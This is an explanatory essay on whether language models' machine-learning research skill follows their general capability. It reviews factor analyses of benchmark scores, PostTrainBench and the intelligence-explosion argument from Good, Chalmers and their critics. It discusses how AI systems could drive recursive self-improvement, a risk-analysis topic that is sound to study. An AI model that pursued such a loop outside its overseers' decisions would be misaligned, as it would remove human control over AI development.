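# Whether machine-learning research ability follows the general capability of language models

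## What a general factor is and what counts as machine-learning research ability

Large language models are computer programs that learn to produce text by training on very large collections of writing, and most of the leading ones can also write and run code. Researchers compare them with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A model that does well on a mathematics benchmark, for example, usually also does well on benchmarks of coding, science and general knowledge. A single number, which statisticians call a general factor, can therefore summarize much of the difference between models.

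Machine-learning research ability is skill at the work that produces better AI models. It includes writing training code, choosing and running experiments, and training models. This skill could follow the general factor closely, loosely or not at all. How closely it does matters for the argument that AI systems could set off an intelligence explosion by building ever better successors.

### From schoolchildren to language models

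The general factor is an idea from psychology. Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, compared children's rank in school subjects with how finely they could tell apart musical tones, shades and weights. He used correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise together along a straight line, 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when one falls along a straight line as the other rises. At one preparatory school, he calculated the correlations among classics, French, English, mathematics, pitch discrimination and musical talent. All fifteen were positive, ranging from 0.83 between classics and French to 0.40 between musical talent and pitch discrimination.

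Psychologists now use the term "positive manifold" for this pattern, in which every pair of tests in a battery correlates positively. Spearman explained it by proposing that every activity draws to some degree on a "common fundamental Function" and also on something specific to that activity. He estimated the common share at 99% for classics, 74% for mathematics, 49% for music and 19% for telling weights apart.

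Spearman also found that closely related subjects share something beyond the general factor. Two Latin exercises (translation and grammar) had a common element, and so did two French ones (prose and dictation), but these two elements correlated at only 0.86. Squaring that gives 74% in common, and he took the other 26% to be specific to each language. A dimension of skill on which test-takers still differ after accounting for the general factor is now called a separable factor, and research ability might be one.

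The pattern has held up well in people. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, cite average correlations of about 0.45 to 0.50 across wide batteries of human tests, with a general factor that accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance (a measure of how much scores differ). They applied the same method to language models, using models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests.

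Unlike the children in Spearman's school, many public language models are lightly altered copies of one another, so a sample of models can count the same test-taker many times. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website for sharing them, and ended with 591 after removing near-duplicates and models no longer on the site. A general factor summarizes correlations, and different causes can produce the same correlations. Ilić and Gignac left open whether a general factor in models would reflect something like intelligence or accumulated expertise.

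### The one-factor model

In its simplest form the model gives each test-taker one value on the general factor and treats every test score as

score = loading × factor + remainder

where both the scores and the factor are standardised, meaning that they have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The loading is then the correlation between the test and the factor. The remainder covers everything else that moves the score, including skill specific to that test and plain luck.

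If a coding benchmark has a loading of 0.8, the factor accounts for 0.8² = 0.64, or 64%, of the variance in its scores, and the remainder accounts for the other 36%. A model two standard deviations above average on the factor should score about 1.6 standard deviations above average on the benchmark, give or take 0.6 (the square root of 0.36). So individual models can do much better or worse than expected even when the loading is high.

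If a research benchmark has a loading of 0.7 and the two tests' remainders are unrelated, the tests share only the factor and should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Spearman's own figures give an idea of how well such predictions work. He estimated loadings of 0.92 for French and 0.86 for mathematics, which predict a correlation of 0.79. The two subjects correlated at 0.67 in the raw marks, and at about 0.78 after he corrected for unreliable measurement. English and mathematics fit less well, with a predicted correlation of 0.77 and a corrected one of 0.72.

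The same arithmetic shows how a separable research factor would appear. Suppose two research benchmarks each load at 0.7 on a general factor estimated from other tests. That factor alone predicts a correlation of 0.49 between them. If the actual correlation is 0.70, the extra 0.21 must come from the remainders. Each remainder has a variance of 0.51, so the two remainders would correlate at 0.21 / 0.51, or about 0.41. A similar surplus across several research benchmarks would be evidence that they share a skill beyond general ability. A large remainder on one benchmark is much weaker evidence, because it may be mostly noise.

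### Factor analysis and principal component analysis

Researchers extract a general dimension from a table of scores in two main ways. Factor analysis follows the equation above, separating out a remainder for each test and finding what explains the correlations between tests. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of all the scores that varies most across test-takers. It doesn't separate out a remainder, so the result includes some of each test's specific skill and noise.

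The practical effect is that components look stronger than factors. de Winter and Dodou (2016), in *Common factor analysis versus principal component analysis*, give a formula for the tidy case in which every test has the same loading on a single factor:

component loading = √( loading² + (1 − loading²) / number of tests )

If five tests each load at 0.7 on a general factor, that factor explains 49% of their variance, but the first principal component explains 59%, with loadings of 0.77. With twenty tests, the component loadings fall to 0.72, close to the factor loadings. Even five tests with nothing in common would yield a first component that explains 20% of the variance. When there are only a few benchmarks, an estimate of the general factor's share of variance from principal components is therefore somewhat too high.

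The choice of method also affects whether a research factor can appear. Principal component analysis can devote a component to a single unusual test. Factor analysis needs at least two tests that have something in common, so if a battery has only one research benchmark, anything special about it is left in that benchmark's remainder. However, de Winter and Dodou cite simulations in which principal component analysis tended to merge a weak factor into stronger ones. They also quote Arthur Jensen, a psychologist known for work on general intelligence, who often ran both methods on the same data and found hardly any difference. The formula predicts this for large batteries with high loadings, but few research benchmarks exist and few models have taken all of them.

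### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Both methods work best with a full table of scores, and for language models the table is full of holes. Old benchmarks become too easy and fall out of use, while nobody goes back to run old models on the new ones. The research organisation Epoch AI deals with this through the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts models and benchmarks on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the idea. Each model has a capability, each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, and

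expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope governs how fast the score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a steep slope, a model's expected score rises from 25% at an ECI of 140 to 72% at 150. On WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, it rises only from 39% to 59% over the same range. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks to each other, so Epoch AI can compare two models that have no test in common. The numbers have no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On this scale, GPT-4, from March 2023,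 is at 126 and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, is at 162 (90% interval about 159 to 166).

ECI assumes that one number can capture everything a model can do. Ho and colleagues write that this is not literally true and that they chose a single number for simplicity. A distinct research skill would have to appear in the residuals, which are the gaps between a model's actual scores and the scores the index predicts. Epoch AI's *Overview* counts 41 component benchmarks, and the collection has included tests close to research work, such as WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual datasets. When the index serves as the measure of general ability, its correlation with such a test is therefore partly a correlation of the test with itself.

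### Four parts of research ability

The most heavily tested part of machine-learning research is engineering to a given metric. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) collects 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a dataset. Each competition sets the problem, the data and the measure of success in advance. An agent (a language model that can use tools and act over many steps) prepares the data and trains a model, and the researchers compare its result with the human leaderboard.

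Open-ended work in a research environment leaves more to the agent. The agent might receive a working codebase, some computing power and an aim, such as making a training run reach the same quality in less time. The result still has a score, but nobody tells the agent how to achieve the aim. The agent has to find out what is slowing the run down by testing its own guesses.

Judging what to try is harder to isolate. Experiments take time and computing power, so a researcher who can predict which of two ideas will work has a large advantage over one who must run both. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) includes a log that shows poor judgment of this kind. Claude Opus 4.5 had ten hours to improve a small model at writing Python functions. It launched a run over 203,178 training examples that would have needed almost fifteen hours, lost nearly six hours before the run timed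 out, and then cut the set to 20,000. The small model still went from solving none of the problems in a first check to solving 37.3% of a larger set. The training code worked, but Claude misjudged how much training would fit into the time. Some newer systems, such as *TrainExplorer* (2026), treat planning a training strategy as a separate step from executing it.

Training models is the part of machine-learning research that comes closest to AI improving AI. PostTrainBench tests post-training, the stage that turns a base model that only continues text into a useful assistant. Rank and colleagues give the agent a base model, a target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one H100, a graphics processor common in AI work, but no starter code or training data. The score is a weighted average of the trained models' performance across 28 combinations of four base models and seven target benchmarks.

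Such tests ask an agent to train a different model, so it is misleading to call them self-training or self-improvement, as people sometimes do. The base models in PostTrainBench have between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than a leading agent is likely to have, and the rules forbid the agent to fine-tune any other model. *TrainExplorer* uses the same four small models. When Claude Opus 4.6 does well, it improves a small model made by another company and is itself unchanged. Skill at improving a 4-billion-parameter model in ten hours may carry over to improving a model as strong as the agent, but PostTrainBench does not measure whether it does.

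These parts overlap in practice. An agent in PostTrainBench has to write code, work without guidance and decide what to try, so its score blends all four. The score also depends on the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions and a loop in which to act. GPT-5.1 Codex Max reached about 20% with OpenAI's own harness and 7.7% with an open-source one, while Claude Opus 4.5 got about 17% either way. The score therefore measures a model together with its harness. Scores also vary by chance. On one target benchmark, which tests whether a model can call software functions correctly, the models that Opus 4.6 trained averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 17.8 points across repeated runs. Noise that large lowers a test's correlation with everything else, which could easily be mistaken for independence from general ability.

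### Three readings of the question

"Does research ability follow general ability?" can mean three things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

Research ability may follow general capability in the sense that scores on the two correlate across models, which can be checked with a table of models and benchmarks. But the correlation could come from a common cause unrelated to shared skill. Spearman had this problem with age. In one small group of test-takers, fine sensory discrimination seemed to go with low intelligence, at a correlation of −0.39, but when he removed the effect of age the correlation became +0.41. The group was too small for the exact values to be reliable, but the change of sign shows that an outside variable can reverse a correlation. For models, the obvious counterpart to age is release date, because newer models tend to be better at nearly everything. The equivalent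 of Spearman's correction is date adjustment, which removes from each score the part that the release date predicts.

It can also mean that research skill rises in proportion, so that a given rise in general capability brings an equal or larger rise in the ability to build more capable models. Correlation is not enough to establish this. For example, four models with ECI values of 130, 140, 150 and 160 might score 10, 11, 12 and 13 on one research test and 10, 20, 40 and 80 on another. The correlation with ECI is 1.00 for the first test, where the models barely improve, and 0.96 for the second, where their scores double at every step. Factor analysis standardises the scores, which removes the information needed to judge proportionality.

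The units of the general index make this harder still. The index has an arbitrary zero, so "ten per cent more capable" has no meaning on it. Epoch AI also warns that other quantities need not be linear in ECI. When the index launched, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon published by the evaluation organisation METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a set success rate. Steady gains on the index would therefore appear as repeated doublings of the time horizon, so anyone claiming proportionality has to state the units.

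Finally, it can mean that training one ability raises the other. This is a causal claim, which only an intervention can test directly. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Lvu (2026) built 281 model-training tasks and used them to teach agents to do post-training. The two resulting models gained 8.74 and 16.87 points on PostTrainBench over the models they started from. The larger one, with 35 billion parameters, reached 29.95, which Lvu describes as level with GPT-5.5. Practice at research tasks can evidently raise scores on a research test considerably. To learn whether the practice also raised general ability, one would compare the same models on unrelated benchmarks before and after training. For the reverse experiment, one would train a model on mathematics or general coding and test whether it got better at training other models.

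## What the intelligence explosion argument requires of research ability

The idea that AI could set off an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In a 1965 article he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. If the new machines can do the same, the result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

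Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine includes skill at machine design. A model that surpasses every lawyer, doctor and chess player but is a mediocre AI researcher would not count as ultraintelligent, and his argument would not apply to it. Applying the argument to real models therefore requires knowing whether research skill improves along with their other abilities.

### From intelligence to a self-amplifying capacity

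The philosopher David Chalmers put the argument in a stricter form in *The Singularity* (2010). He calls a system AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ if it is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are that AI will exist before long (within centuries), that AI+ will follow soon after (within decades), and that AI++ will follow soon after that. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create others, such as a war, a ban or lack of interest.

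The step from AI+ to AI++ works only if each system can build something significantly more intelligent than its creator could have built. This assumes what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence "always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems". He considers this the most crucial assumption in the argument, and thinks denying it is perhaps the most promising way to resist the argument. The thesis could fail because intelligence has an upper limit, because returns diminish, or because "systems that are more intelligent need not be better designers".

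Some people doubt that intelligence is a single measurable thing, so Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that doesn't rely on it. He replaces intelligence with a self-amplifying capacity, G, meaning that increases in G "go along with proportionate (or greater) increases in the ability to create systems" that have G. He assumes that people can create systems with more G than they have, and that G brings with it "a correlated cognitive capacity H that we care about". For example, G could be programming ability and H some kind of reasoning. If these assumptions hold, then absent defeaters, both G and H will explode.

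His formal definition shows how strong the condition on G is. Let G(a) be the amount of the capacity that system a has, and G′(a) the highest amount in any system that a is able to create. Whenever a has more G than b, it must be true that

G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b)

Suppose people build a system with 10% more G than they have. Under what Chalmers calls strict tracking, that system can build one with at least 10% more G than its own, and so on, so a hundredfold increase takes at most 49 generations.

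H only has to track G loosely, meaning that for any level of H, some level of G is high enough to guarantee it. H could rise far more slowly than G and still meet this condition. In the version of the argument about intelligence, general intelligence fills both roles, so the ability to build better systems has to rise in proportion to general capability. In the version about G, research ability has to rise in proportion only to itself, and other abilities can rise more slowly.

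Chalmers adds that these relations need to hold only within some type of system. One line of models at one company could be enough, even if research skill and general ability were poorly correlated across publicly available models.

### Why correlation is not enough

Even a perfect correlation would not show whether research skill rises in proportion to general capability, because the answer can depend on where the general index puts its zero. Suppose five models have general scores of 130, 140, 150, 160 and 170 and research scores of 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14, a correlation of 1.00. From the first model to the last, the general score rises by 31% and the research score by 40%, which is more than proportionate. Subtracting 100 from every general score leaves the correlation unchanged but raises the general increase to 133%, so the research increase becomes far less than proportionate. Chalmers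 acknowledges that for almost any measure of intelligence on which his argument succeeds, there is a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails. He therefore limits the argument to measures that fit the intuitive idea of intelligence reasonably well.

A better test would measure each model and the best successor it can build on the same scale. Suppose the five models could build successors at 140, 148, 156, 164 and 172. The correlation between a model's level and its successor's is again 1.00, but the improvement over the builder shrinks from 10 points to 2. If each successor builds the next and this pattern continues, a series starting at 130 goes to 140, 148 and 154.4, but never gets past 180.

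### The feedback sum

In that example each point of gain in one generation yields 0.8 points in the next. Call this number k. If the first gain is one unit, the total over all generations is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k), as long as k is below 1

With k = 0.5 the total is 2 units, and with k = 0.9 it is 10. At k = 1 every generation adds one unit, so the total grows without limit. With k = 1.1 it reaches about 16 units after ten generations and more than 1,100 after fifty.

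Strict tracking requires k to be at least 1, which already means compound growth if the gains are percentages. Chalmers illustrates diminishing returns with gains of 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, which is k = 0.5. If that pattern continued forever, the gains would compound to an improvement of only about 21%.

The loop's speed does not depend on k alone. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) uses the first nuclear reactor to introduce k, though he says he does not mean it as an argument by analogy. In the Chicago pile in 1942, k was 1.0006, meaning that each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out after a delay. If the pile had reached the same k without needing the delayed neutrons, the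 count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

AI development has long delays too, since designing and training a new model can take months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) works out the mathematics for loops that advance in separate steps. Growth can be faster than exponential even when every step takes the same time. But capability can only approach infinity by a fixed date if the time per step shrinks towards zero quickly enough, which is unlikely for a loop that includes training runs. A loop can also matter a great deal without exploding. If AI made research ten times faster, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress at the old pace.

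### Three ways research skill could relate to general ability

If research skill follows the general factor, any training that makes models more capable overall also makes them better AI researchers, and they can then help make the next models more capable. This is the loop that Good had in mind, and it can start without anyone training research skill specifically. A published index of general capability would also be a fair guide to how close the loop was. The loop could still stop, like the series that stops short of 180, if each gain in general ability produced too small a gain in the next model.

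Research skill could instead be a separable factor that developers can raise on its own, as Lvu's training of agents on model-training tasks suggests to some extent. In that case research skill takes the place of G, so the loop could start in a model that was unremarkable at most other things, and a general index would give little warning. But the loop would require models to build successors that were better at AI research than they were, which takes more than skill at training small models for set tasks.

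A loop confined to research skill might not raise any other ability, a problem Chalmers calls a correlation obstacle. Programming ability might explode, for instance, without any gain in the ability to solve social problems or make peace. Chalmers answers that the exploding ability need not correlate with another ability directly, as long as it correlates with the capacity to create systems with that other ability. An AI system with enormous research skill and no legal knowledge might be very good at training a model to practise law, but somebody, or the system itself, would have to choose to do so.

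The new model would also need something to learn from. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that much recent progress has relied on training with rewards that a computer can check, and that performance may level off without them. Research efficiency could then improve without limit while a broader measure of ability did not. Gains from a loop confined to research skill would probably spread first to mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and only later, if at all, to work whose quality is a matter of judgment.

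The least explosive possibility is that research skill is separable from general capability and lags behind it. Models would get better at most work while people kept doing the parts of AI research that models do badly. General gains would add little to the next generation, so k for the models' own contribution would stay low. AI could still speed up research by taking over coding and routine experiments. But the lag might not last, since developers have a strong reason to work on what limits their progress. If they closed it, the loop could start with models that were already highly capable.

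### Objections to proportionality

David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving only because companies put far more money and people into the work. Thorstad says this decline comes from the problems rather than the people working on them, so AI researchers would face it too.

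Economists have a standard model of this effect, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes how it changes when AI does the research:

rate of progress = constant × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here L is the amount of research labor, A is the level of technology, λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, the percentage growth rate of A falls as A rises. But if A is the efficiency of AI systems that do the research, L grows with A because the same computers supply more labor. The rate of progress then depends on A to the power 1 + λ − β. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.4, that power is 1.3, and growth is faster than exponential even though ideas keep getting harder to find.

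Falling research productivity does not by itself rule out an intelligence explosion, because the outcome also depends on how much labor each improvement adds. But this argument assumes AI that can already do research as well as people, and improvements that make such AI cheaper to run instead of more intelligent. If research skill lags behind general capability, the added labor will lack the skill that research needs. *Rebooting the Singularity*, by Tom Davidson and a co-author, gives a similar reply to recent philosophical critics, using its own growth model and evidence from progress in machine learning.

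Thorstad also raises bottlenecks as an objection. If the parts of a process that take nine-tenths of the time become instant and the rest does not change, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Similarly, a model's weakest research skill can limit how fast it makes progress. A model that writes flawless training code but chooses experiments badly will still spend weeks on uninformative runs.

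François Chollet, the creator of the Keras deep learning library, makes a similar objection in his essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He argues that when one part of a system improves itself, other parts become bottlenecks, and that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in AI design. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) counters with a thought experiment in which AI researchers think a thousand times faster but must use existing computers. Progress might then be only fifty times faster. That figure is a guess, but only very severe bottlenecks would eliminate the speedup entirely.

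Chollet also denies that general intelligence exists. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. MIRI answers that this average gives patternless problems the same weight as patterned ones, while the real world is full of patterns. For example, a rule that always gives a coin a 73% chance of heads is right only for coins with that bias. A rule that starts at 50% and adjusts to the flips so far soon does almost as well on those coins, and it also works for coins with other biases. This is a good reply to the claim that no ability can be general, but it doesn't show that a general ability brings skill at building AI. The coin rule can learn the bias of any coin, but it can't design a better rule.

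There is little direct evidence for proportionality. Chalmers gives the example of Alan Turing, whose design ability was greater than the average person's by a relatively small amount, but who designed a computer while the average person designed "nothing of importance". Thorstad replies that this is one moment, very early in the history of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. The example can't show that the same returns would last through many rounds of self-improvement.

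Chalmers admitted in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) that he had no knockdown argument, and he repeated a parody from a teacher that has the same form as Good's argument. A superteacher, who surpasses every existing teacher, could teach even better teachers, so there would be a "teaching explosion". The parody may fail on proportionality, because a teacher who is 10% better does not necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching.

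Thorstad also objects that the Turing example confuses intelligence with the ability to design. He thinks many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design intelligent systems. If the example is restated in terms of design ability alone, it isn't obvious that Turing's advantage was small, or that the machines he designed could design anything. Language models can at least write training code and train other models, so researchers can measure their design ability and compare it with their scores on tests of general capability.

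## Factor analyses of broad benchmark scores

Comparing machine-learning research ability with general capability assumes that one number can represent general capability. Since 2023, several groups have tested this assumption by running factor analyses on tables of benchmark scores. Different groups have reported one, three, five and eight factors, and much of the disagreement comes from their rules for deciding how many factors to keep.

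### Results from one factor to eight

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models from 2020 to early 2023 on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of language-model tests. They extracted three factors that together accounted for 82% of the variance: comprehension (answering questions about a passage, summarising news), reasoning (mathematics problems, pattern puzzles) and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). Correlations between the factors ranged from 0.22 to 0.51.

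Instruction tuning, which trains a model to carry out requests, correlated positively with reasoning scores (0.44) and negatively with language-modelling scores (−0.50). A single general factor could not produce opposite signs, so reasoning and language modelling appear to be distinct factors. But the sample had only 29 language models, and the three-factor model fit badly, scoring 0.70 on an index where 0.95 counts as a good fit. A Bayesian method, which handles small samples better, sorted the tasks into much the same three groups. The language-modelling factor may also partly reflect how the tests are scored, since its main tests measure how well a model predicts text, while most of the others grade answers.

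Ilić and Gignac found a much stronger general factor in their 591 models. Nine of their twelve tests came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, and the other three covered common sense, reading and school arithmetic. All 66 correlations between the tests were positive, averaging 0.73, and the general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. They had expected to find four narrower factors as well but found only one, which covered knowledge and reading. That factor is provisional because their planned model failed, producing some negative variance estimates, and they found the final model by exploring the same data.

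The 66% is probably a little high for broader sets of tests. Three of the twelve tests, all mixtures of knowledge questions, correlated with each other at 0.98 or 0.99, so they are close to one test counted three times. Long tests also contain little noise, which raises correlations. The average correlation among the six shortest tests was 0.63.

At the other extreme, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, ran 60 models on 44 tasks and extracted eight factors. Tasks that look alike sometimes landed on different factors. For example, a test of spotting paraphrases and a test of judging whether a sentence answers a question landed on different factors, though both come from the same language-understanding suite. All eight factors reappeared when Maimon and colleagues removed 30% of the models at random. However, they required the factors to be uncorrelated, which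 would spread any general ability over several factors, so their result is compatible with a strong general factor.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) used by far the largest sample, with 4,395 models from a Hugging Face leaderboard. It analyzed their scores on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles that includes parsing logical formulas and detecting sarcasm. Kearns kept five factors, and the largest accounted for 72% of the common variance (the variance all five explain together).

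That dominance depended on how the scores were scaled. Kearns also ran the analysis after a transformation that corrects for guessing and stretches differences near the ends of the scale. The largest factor then accounted for only 41% of the common variance, and the next one for 37%. Adding model size to the analysis, the change Kearns mainly wanted to test, hardly altered this split.

None of these four batteries contained a machine-learning research task, so a research factor could not have appeared in any of them. They consist of questions to answer and texts to write or predict, and none requires training a model or running an experiment.

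### How many factors to keep

The usual rules for choosing the number of factors are based on eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue is the variance that one component accounts for, on a scale where each benchmark has a variance of 1. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed twelve benchmarks, so the eigenvalues add up to 12. The first was 9.53, or 79% of the total, and the second was 0.91.

The Kaiser rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, because a component should account for more variance than a single test does. On Zhu's data, it keeps one component. But random numbers also produce eigenvalues above 1, because some unrelated tests correlate by chance in a finite sample.

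Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn introduced in 1965, accounts for that luck. The researcher generates many random tables with the same numbers of models and tests, and keeps a component only if its eigenvalue exceeds the 95th percentile of the matching eigenvalues in the random tables. For Zhu's sample of 96 models, the threshold was 1.79 for the first component and 1.57 for the second, so again only one component was kept.

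| Study | Models | Tests | Rule | Factors kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Parallel analysis | 1, with a narrower one added later |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser rule and 85% of variance | 8 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Parallel analysis | 5 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Parallel analysis | 1 |

Maimon and colleagues got eight factors by combining the Kaiser rule with a requirement that the factors account for 85% of the variance. Purely random scores for 44 tasks and only 60 models would produce more than a dozen eigenvalues above 1, so the Kaiser rule is very easy to meet. The 85% requirement can raise the count further, because meeting it may require including weak factors.

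Burnell and colleagues got their three factors from the Hull method, which balances fit against simplicity. It stops adding factors when another would improve the fit too little to justify the extra complexity. The method is designed to describe the correlations well, and parallel analysis only to rule out chance.

Parallel analysis also depends on sample size. Chance produces much weaker patterns among thousands of models than among dozens, so a larger sample lets the analysis detect smaller factors. This is probably part of why Kearns kept five factors and Zhu kept one, though their tests also differed. A small research factor could go undetected in a sample of a hundred models.

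An analysis can select one factor even when one factor doesn't describe the data well. Ilić and Gignac's analysis selected one, but the one-factor model scored only 0.81 on another fit index, where 0.95 counts as good. They also cite an estimate that parallel analysis picks the wrong number of factors about a quarter of the time. On Zhu's data, a criterion that accepts any worthwhile improvement in fit would have kept four factors.

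### Whether the general factor is weakening

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) argues that the general factor has weakened as AI companies have begun to specialise. The most striking evidence comes from four benchmarks: MMLU, two mathematics tests and a test of short programming problems. The first principal component accounted for 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among models from September 2024 onwards. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived that September.

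The 92% comes from eight models and the 64% from only four. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few for parallel analysis. Four unrelated benchmarks scored on four models would typically give a first component of about 60% by chance. When Krakauer instead added new models one at a time and kept the old ones, the first component's share stayed between 92% and 95%.

A fairer comparison adds GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and uses seven models in each period. The share falls from 92% in the year to March 2024 to 77% in the following six months, and parallel analysis keeps one factor in both periods. This is some evidence of a decline, but seven models per period is still a very small sample.

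Krakauer also removed the first component from the scores of 19 models on these five benchmarks and correlated the remainders. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, which Krakauer interprets as trade-offs between skills. However, removing the component would produce much of this pattern by itself. All five benchmarks have nearly equal weight in the component, so each model's remainders must add up to roughly zero. The average correlation must therefore be about −1/4, and Krakauer's was −0.24.

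The positive correlations are more informative. Competition mathematics and GPQA Diamond still correlated at 0.59, and school arithmetic and short programs at 0.53. Models may therefore differ somewhat in hard reasoning and in routine execution, apart from their general ability. Machine-learning research needs both, but it was not among the benchmarks analyzed.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) again reports a single general factor, this time in a larger sample of 156 models and ten standard benchmarks. The researchers also adapted three psychological tests designed for people, which cover abstract reasoning, working memory and mental flexibility but involve no research work.

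Scores on the new tests correlated with scores on the standard benchmarks, but many models did far worse when a task came as an image. On a spatial memory task, GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 from images alone and 0.99 with text added. A model's general score can therefore poorly predict how it will do on kinds of tasks that the general benchmarks leave out.

### Epoch AI's second component

Epoch AI has calculated rank correlations, which compare the order of the models instead of their exact scores, among 17 benchmarks. The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks from the same category (mathematics, coding, reasoning or other), compared with 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories. Subject matter therefore makes a fairly small difference.

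Some of these correlations use data from as few as five models, and a wide spread of release dates can inflate them. Research was not a separate category, though one of the benchmarks, METR's time horizon, is based partly on machine-learning engineering tasks.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The analysis covers benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. Epoch AI estimated missing scores from the five most similar models, which may make the pattern look tidier than it is. The first component accounted for about half of the variance. Every benchmark had a positive weight on this component, including WeirdML, the test closest to machine-learning research.

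The second component had large positive weights on agentic tasks, such as simulated office work, operating a computer and building factories in the game Factorio. It had negative weights on two vision benchmarks and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. The five highest-ranked models on this component were all versions of Claude, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and the five lowest were all OpenAI models, including GPT-5.

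The component describes a model's relative strengths after its overall level is removed, so a model can rank low here without being bad at agentic tasks. GPT-5, for example, was one of the strongest models in the data, but its mathematics and vision were better than its agentic work would suggest.

Research agents also have to act over many steps, so the second component is the most likely place in public benchmark data to find part of a research skill. But the evidence for this component is thin. It was only borderline significant in parallel analysis, and a contrast between two companies' models could come from many differences in how the companies train them. Epoch AI thinks the contrast probably reflects Anthropic's focus on agentic coding, and takes it as slight evidence that gains in one area don't automatically carry over to others.

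### Zhu's structural and predictive tests

Zhu asked whether economic benchmarks measure anything that a general index doesn't, which is also the question here for research benchmarks. The data came from the public leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that runs all the models itself with a single harness. On 6 July 2026 the leaderboard listed 548 configurations, each being one model at one reasoning setting. Of these, 421 had enough scores to enter the study, but the main results come from the 96 that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

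Four of the twelve benchmarks are proxies for paid work. GDPval compares models' work on professional tasks, Terminal-Bench v2.1 tests command-line tasks, τ³-Banking covers banking procedures, and τ²-Bench tests tool use in conversation with a simulated user. The other eight cover scientific knowledge, physics problems, scientific and command-line coding, long documents, and instruction following. None of the twelve is a dedicated test of machine-learning research.

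Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds in advance. The plan's file is dated 59 minutes before the data were captured, but Zhu deposited it publicly only afterwards.

The structural test counts economic ability as separate if, after date adjustment, parallel analysis keeps a factor on which all four economic benchmarks load at 0.40 or more, and more strongly than on any other factor. Parallel analysis kept only one factor in total, so the test found no separate economic ability.

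When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the four benchmarks did load on the same factor (1.01 for Terminal-Bench v2.1, 0.84 for GDPval, 0.54 for τ³-Banking and 0.50 for τ²-Bench). But a harder set of command-line tasks, which Zhu had classed as scientific coding, also loaded on it at 0.82, and a test of broad knowledge at 0.69. The factor looks more like skill at agentic work than economic ability.

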